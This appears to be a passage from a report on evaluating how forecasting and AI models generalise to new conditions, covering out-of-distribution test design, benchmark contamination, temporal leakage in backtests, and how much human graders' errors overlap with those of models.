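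Forecasters of rare events have even less feedback. Weather and flu forecasters soon see what happened and can correct their forecasts the following day or week. But someone preparing for a new kind of disaster can't find out in time which of their ideas is right. An AI model could easily write 5,000 scenarios for the next decade, and one might describe what actually happens, but no program can reject the other 4,999 in advance.

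## How to test generalisation to new conditions

Developers can put a predictor in conditions it has not met and measure how badly it does, but their most common test doesn't do this. A developer shuffles the past cases, trains a model on perhaps four fifths of them and tests it on the rest. Because the split is random, the test cases have the same range and pattern as the training cases. A good score shows only that the model can handle new cases of known kinds, the mildest form of novelty.

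A random split is an even easier test for a model when the records were collected over time. If a developer holds out one week in March, the model can learn from the weeks before and after it, whereas a real forecaster would have data only from earlier weeks.

### A test for each kind of novelty

To test whether a model can predict events stronger than any on record, a developer can leave the strongest known events out of the training data and test the model on them, as Sun and colleagues did with storms. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) uses a similar method to test programs that look for the equation behind a set of points. If a program learned from inputs between −5 and 5, the test uses inputs from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. Many of the equations the programs found were accurate inside the training range but inaccurate outside it.

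To test a new combination, the developer removes from the training data every case in which two features occur together and keeps plenty of cases with each one alone. But a case missing from the training data can still be close to cases in it. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a program that learns to reach targets on a chessboard. If all the training targets are on black squares, a target on a white square is new, but it lies between familiar ones. The paper's own test instead puts the training targets near the centre and the test targets near the edge.

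Testing how a predictor handles a changed rule usually requires a simulation, because real changes are rare and the developer needs to know exactly when the change happened. The most useful measure is how many cases the predictor gets wrong before it adjusts. Some runs should contain only unimportant "placebo" changes, because a predictor that drops its old pattern after every surprise would otherwise look adaptable. In the simulated civilisation games, the placebo changes revealed this fault in language models.

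No test can fully cover kinds of things that nobody has thought of. Hidden test cases written by outsiders help, because they may at least be new to the predictor. But outsiders can include only what they can imagine, and people who write questions for forecasting tournaments have the same limit.

### Five tests of one hospital model

In this invented example, a model predicts next week's emergency admissions in a region from the date, the temperature and the number of visits to family doctors. A typical week has 500 admissions. The developer trains a fresh copy of the model for each test and compares it with a simple rule that predicts the same number of admissions as this week.

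| Test | Weeks tested | Model's average error | Simple rule's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weeks from the whole record | 100 | 20 | 45 |
| The latest year, after training on earlier years | 52 | 25 | 45 |
| The ten busiest weeks, withheld from training | 10 | 240 | 90 |
| A region that was not in the training data | 100 | 35 | 45 |
| A simulation, just after a rule changes | 10 | 180 | 60 |

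In the simulation, clinics start treating mild cases at home, so the same amount of illness leads to 40% fewer admissions. The simple rule is off by 200 admissions in the first week and is then accurate again. The model keeps predicting about 500.

In the busiest weeks, the model predicts 240 too few admissions, and a manager who relied on it would run out of beds. The average error over all 272 weeks doesn't show this, because the busiest weeks make up less than 4% of the total. On that average, the model does better than the simple rule, with an error of 40 admissions against 47. A developer who ran only the tests on random weeks and the latest year would see an average error of 22 and miss the problem. It is therefore better to report each test separately, say whether the predictions were too high or too low, and use a score that covers the tails of the forecast.

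The latest-year test is closest to real use, but it includes only what happened that year. For example, the flu season that Google's engineers held back was ordinary. The unseen-region test may be easier than it sounds if the region's people and weather resemble those of regions in the training data.

The test on the busiest weeks has a different weakness. It uses a copy of the model trained without those weeks, but the hospitals will use a final model that has trained on them too. The copy's failure is a warning that the final model may also fail in a week busier than any so far.

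### Tests that are less new than they look

Developers often call a test out-of-distribution because it sounds difficult, but such tests can be easy. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 of them. In each test, a model was trained without one group of materials, such as everything containing magnesium, and then had to predict a property of that group, usually the energy involved in forming the material. Most of the tests were easy. In one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, in 85% of the tests that left out a single element. A much simpler method did so in 68%.

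To find out why, the researchers measured how far the test materials were from the training data. A trained network represents each material as a list of numbers, and similar materials get similar lists. The researchers plotted these lists as points on a two-dimensional map, then calculated the density of training materials around each test material. They counted a test material as outside the training range if this density was below a fixed threshold.

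By this measure, 76% of the magnesium materials were inside the range, even though the network had never trained on magnesium. When the researchers removed oxygen from the training data instead, 87% of the oxygen materials were outside the range, and the network's score on those was close to zero. In a well-known test, models are trained on materials with up to four elements and tested on materials with five or more. Of the test materials, 92% were inside the range, although other researchers had presented success on this test as a sign of a new ability in large models.

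More training data sometimes made predictions worse for materials outside the range of that data. When the researchers removed materials containing hydrogen and increased the rest of the training data from 10,000 materials to a million, the error on hydrogen materials grew fivefold. The map is only a rough guide, because flattening the data loses information and some materials in crowded areas still had large errors.

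A simpler method is to measure the distance from each test case to its nearest neighbour in the training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used this method to check tests of networks that write computer programs. The distances were close to zero for the interpolation test and clearly larger for the extrapolation test.

A test can also stop being new as training data grow. Researchers used to test image-recognition models on blurred or noisy pictures, which older training sets lacked. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar pictures in a huge collection taken from the web. They designed stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. On a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, the difference from the web collection was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for the old one.

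A text-based test can be familiar to a model if its training data contains reworded copies of the questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They represented passages as lists of numbers to find ones similar to the test problems, then used another language model to judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in one programming test and for all the problems in another. The filters that developers normally use would have removed at most 6.5% of these matches.

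Training a model on reworded test questions also raises its scores on the test's other questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Its score on a related test stayed flat, though that test may have been too hard to show any gain. Hiding some of a test's questions is therefore not enough to test generalisation if the training data contain similar ones.

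A case can be far from the training data and still be easy to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses the example of a repeating pattern, where anyone who knows that it repeats can work out many distant values from nearby ones. The test points that could be worked out from the data and the repeating rule were, on average, farther from the training data than those that could not. A program that refused to answer whenever a case was far from its training data would therefore refuse many questions it had enough information to answer. A case close to the training data can also be hard to predict, as when the commuter's timetable changed on an ordinary-looking morning.

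### Backtests and later knowledge

A backtest asks a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. It gives results at once, but the model may have learned the answers in training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe less obvious ways for the answers to leak. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died.

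Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The results still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also found substantial leakage from unfiltered searches and from standard prompts without search.

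The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable, because a model legitimately has more background on events close to its cutoff and its scores can therefore fall over time without contamination. When Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after the models' cutoffs, the check still flagged four of them as contaminated.

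Even a partial leak can greatly improve a score. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w of what it was. The Brier score squares the error, so the share of the penalty that disappears is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives an event a 30% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.49. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12.

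The formula also implies that leaks help most on events that were hard to predict, because a forecast made without the leak scores badly on them. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. At the highest dose, the leak improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth, although the formula predicted an even larger gain on the hardest fifth. A contaminated backtest is therefore least reliable on surprising events, which matter most when testing how well a model handles new conditions.

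Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a jump in performance exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. They found such a jump for GPT-5.5 when they compared its forecasts with archived ones from earlier OpenAI models.

### Telling a model to forget

An easier method is to instruct a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on a certain date. In June 2026, Asai, Lin and colleagues tested this on three language models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* The hardest questions had answers that depended on an event after the cutoff but didn't mention the event. For example, with a cutoff in 2019, the question might be how full offices will be in spring 2020. With a plain instruction, the models chose the right answer for the cutoff date on only 39–62% of these questions.

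The best prompts made the model both restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, and they raised success to 59–71%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's success from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts.

Asai and colleagues also asked one of the models whether each of 900 historical events had happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked 67% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when the cutoff was nine years earlier. The best prompt averaged 90%. But the correct answer was always no, so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. Denying that an event has happened is also much easier than forecasting without being influenced by it.

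*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did better on events from before their training data ended than on later ones. Telling them to ignore everything after 2022 closed 48% of that gap. A reader could not detect the problem from the models' explanations. Almost 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after 2022, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

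Some of the gap may come from harder questions in the later period. To check, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which fell before one model's cutoff and after the other's. The Brier scores were 0.136 and 0.204 respectively. Using the same questions rules out a difference in the questions, but Zhang and Stadie's objection still applies, because the model with the later cutoff also had more recent background information.

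Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date keeps later knowledge out of its predictions. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to estimate when a text was written dated most of GPT-4o's continuations to around the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 wrote text that fit the period but was less coherent. Researchers therefore have to choose between a weak model that lacks later knowledge and a strong one that cannot reliably exclude it, unless they wait for new events to test on.

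### A fair human comparison

Researchers can only claim that people handle novelty better or worse than machines if both take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state any remaining differences in how people and the model were tested.

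It is difficult to give people and models the same information. If hospital planners hear on the news that clinics will treat mild cases at home, and the model receives only numbers, the test partly measures who had more information, not just who generalises better. Either both should get the announcement or neither should.

People and models also need equal chances to learn from feedback. In a large collection of people's attempts at ARC puzzles, participants had up to three tries and found out after each one whether they were right. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first tries to compare people's errors with those of models, which got no feedback. In the hospital test, the planners and the model could both forecast every Monday and receive the true figure a week later. The model could learn from these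 figures only if the developer updated it with each one.

*LAION-C* tested 19 students in a dark laboratory and paid them bonuses for accuracy. The best models matched or beat the best students. Each student saw about 600 pictures and could get used to the distortions, which the models could not do. That favoured the students, but the limit of 2.5 seconds to look at each picture favoured the models, and nobody knows whether the two effects cancel out.

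People and models should also take the test on the same date, because people's expectations change over time. Someone asked about a pandemic in 2019 had very different experience to draw on than someone asked today. ForecastBench's superforecasters and AI systems took the test on different dates.

### Errors that graders share

Some tests can be scored against real outcomes, such as hospital admissions, but others need a person to judge whether an answer is right. If that person expects the same wrong answer that the model gives, they will accept it.

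Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found such mistakes in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup will get colder, but people and models often said it would get warmer. People scored 71% on average across all the scenes. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again, and gave reasons for them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. A grader who thinks the soup gets warmer would mark a model's wrong answer as correct.

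The problem was smaller with stronger models. Two leading ones scored 90% and 87%, and their errors were less like people's.

Expert knowledge does not always help. Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether passages written by language models could plausibly date from 1914. The experts found this difficult and often had to look things up, because they live in the same century as the text the models learned from. They agreed on 79% of the passages, only moderately more than expected by chance.

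To measure how far two sets of errors coincide, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here, a grader and a model agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions, and the grader shares 4 of the model's 20 errors in every 100 answers. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5 and they share 12 of the 20 errors, so the grader would accept more than half of the model's mistakes.

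On the distorted pictures, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Other studies also find that models' errors overlap more with other models' errors than with people's. LeGris and colleagues compared which ARC puzzles were hard for people and for models, and found rank correlations of 0.30–0.34 between people and models and 0.49–0.82 between models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and models could detect AI-generated legal evidence, and reports corresponding correlations of 0.26–0.34 and 0.66–0.84. An AI grader is therefore likely to share more of a model's errors than a person would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

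Although people and models failed on different puzzles, they made similar kinds of mistakes. LeGris and colleagues searched for short programs that reproduced each wrong answer, and found one for about half of them. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Relying on the wrong feature like this was the most common type of error for both people and models.

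People's and models' errors overlap more in forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' errors on ForecastBench were quite strongly correlated, and that prompting the models to think differently from people did not reliably change this. Some overlap is unavoidable, because both people and models fail to predict surprising events. The models may also have copied human forecasts.

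People often miss a model's errors even when they could catch them. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of them while wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found that they corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of AI assistance it tested, even when their overall accuracy rose. Graders may catch more errors if they write down their own answer before seeing the model's. Developers can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones graders miss.

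The benefit of good graders is limited. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

Even if doctors and AI rarely make errors on the same cases overall, they may often do so on unusual ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that breast tumours and other lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose on a scan tend to be hard for AI too. It proposes that hospitals check whether doctors and AI make errors on the same cases. A hospital that did this separately for typical and atypical patients could learn whether its doctors are a safeguard against AI errors for the patients least like those in the training data.
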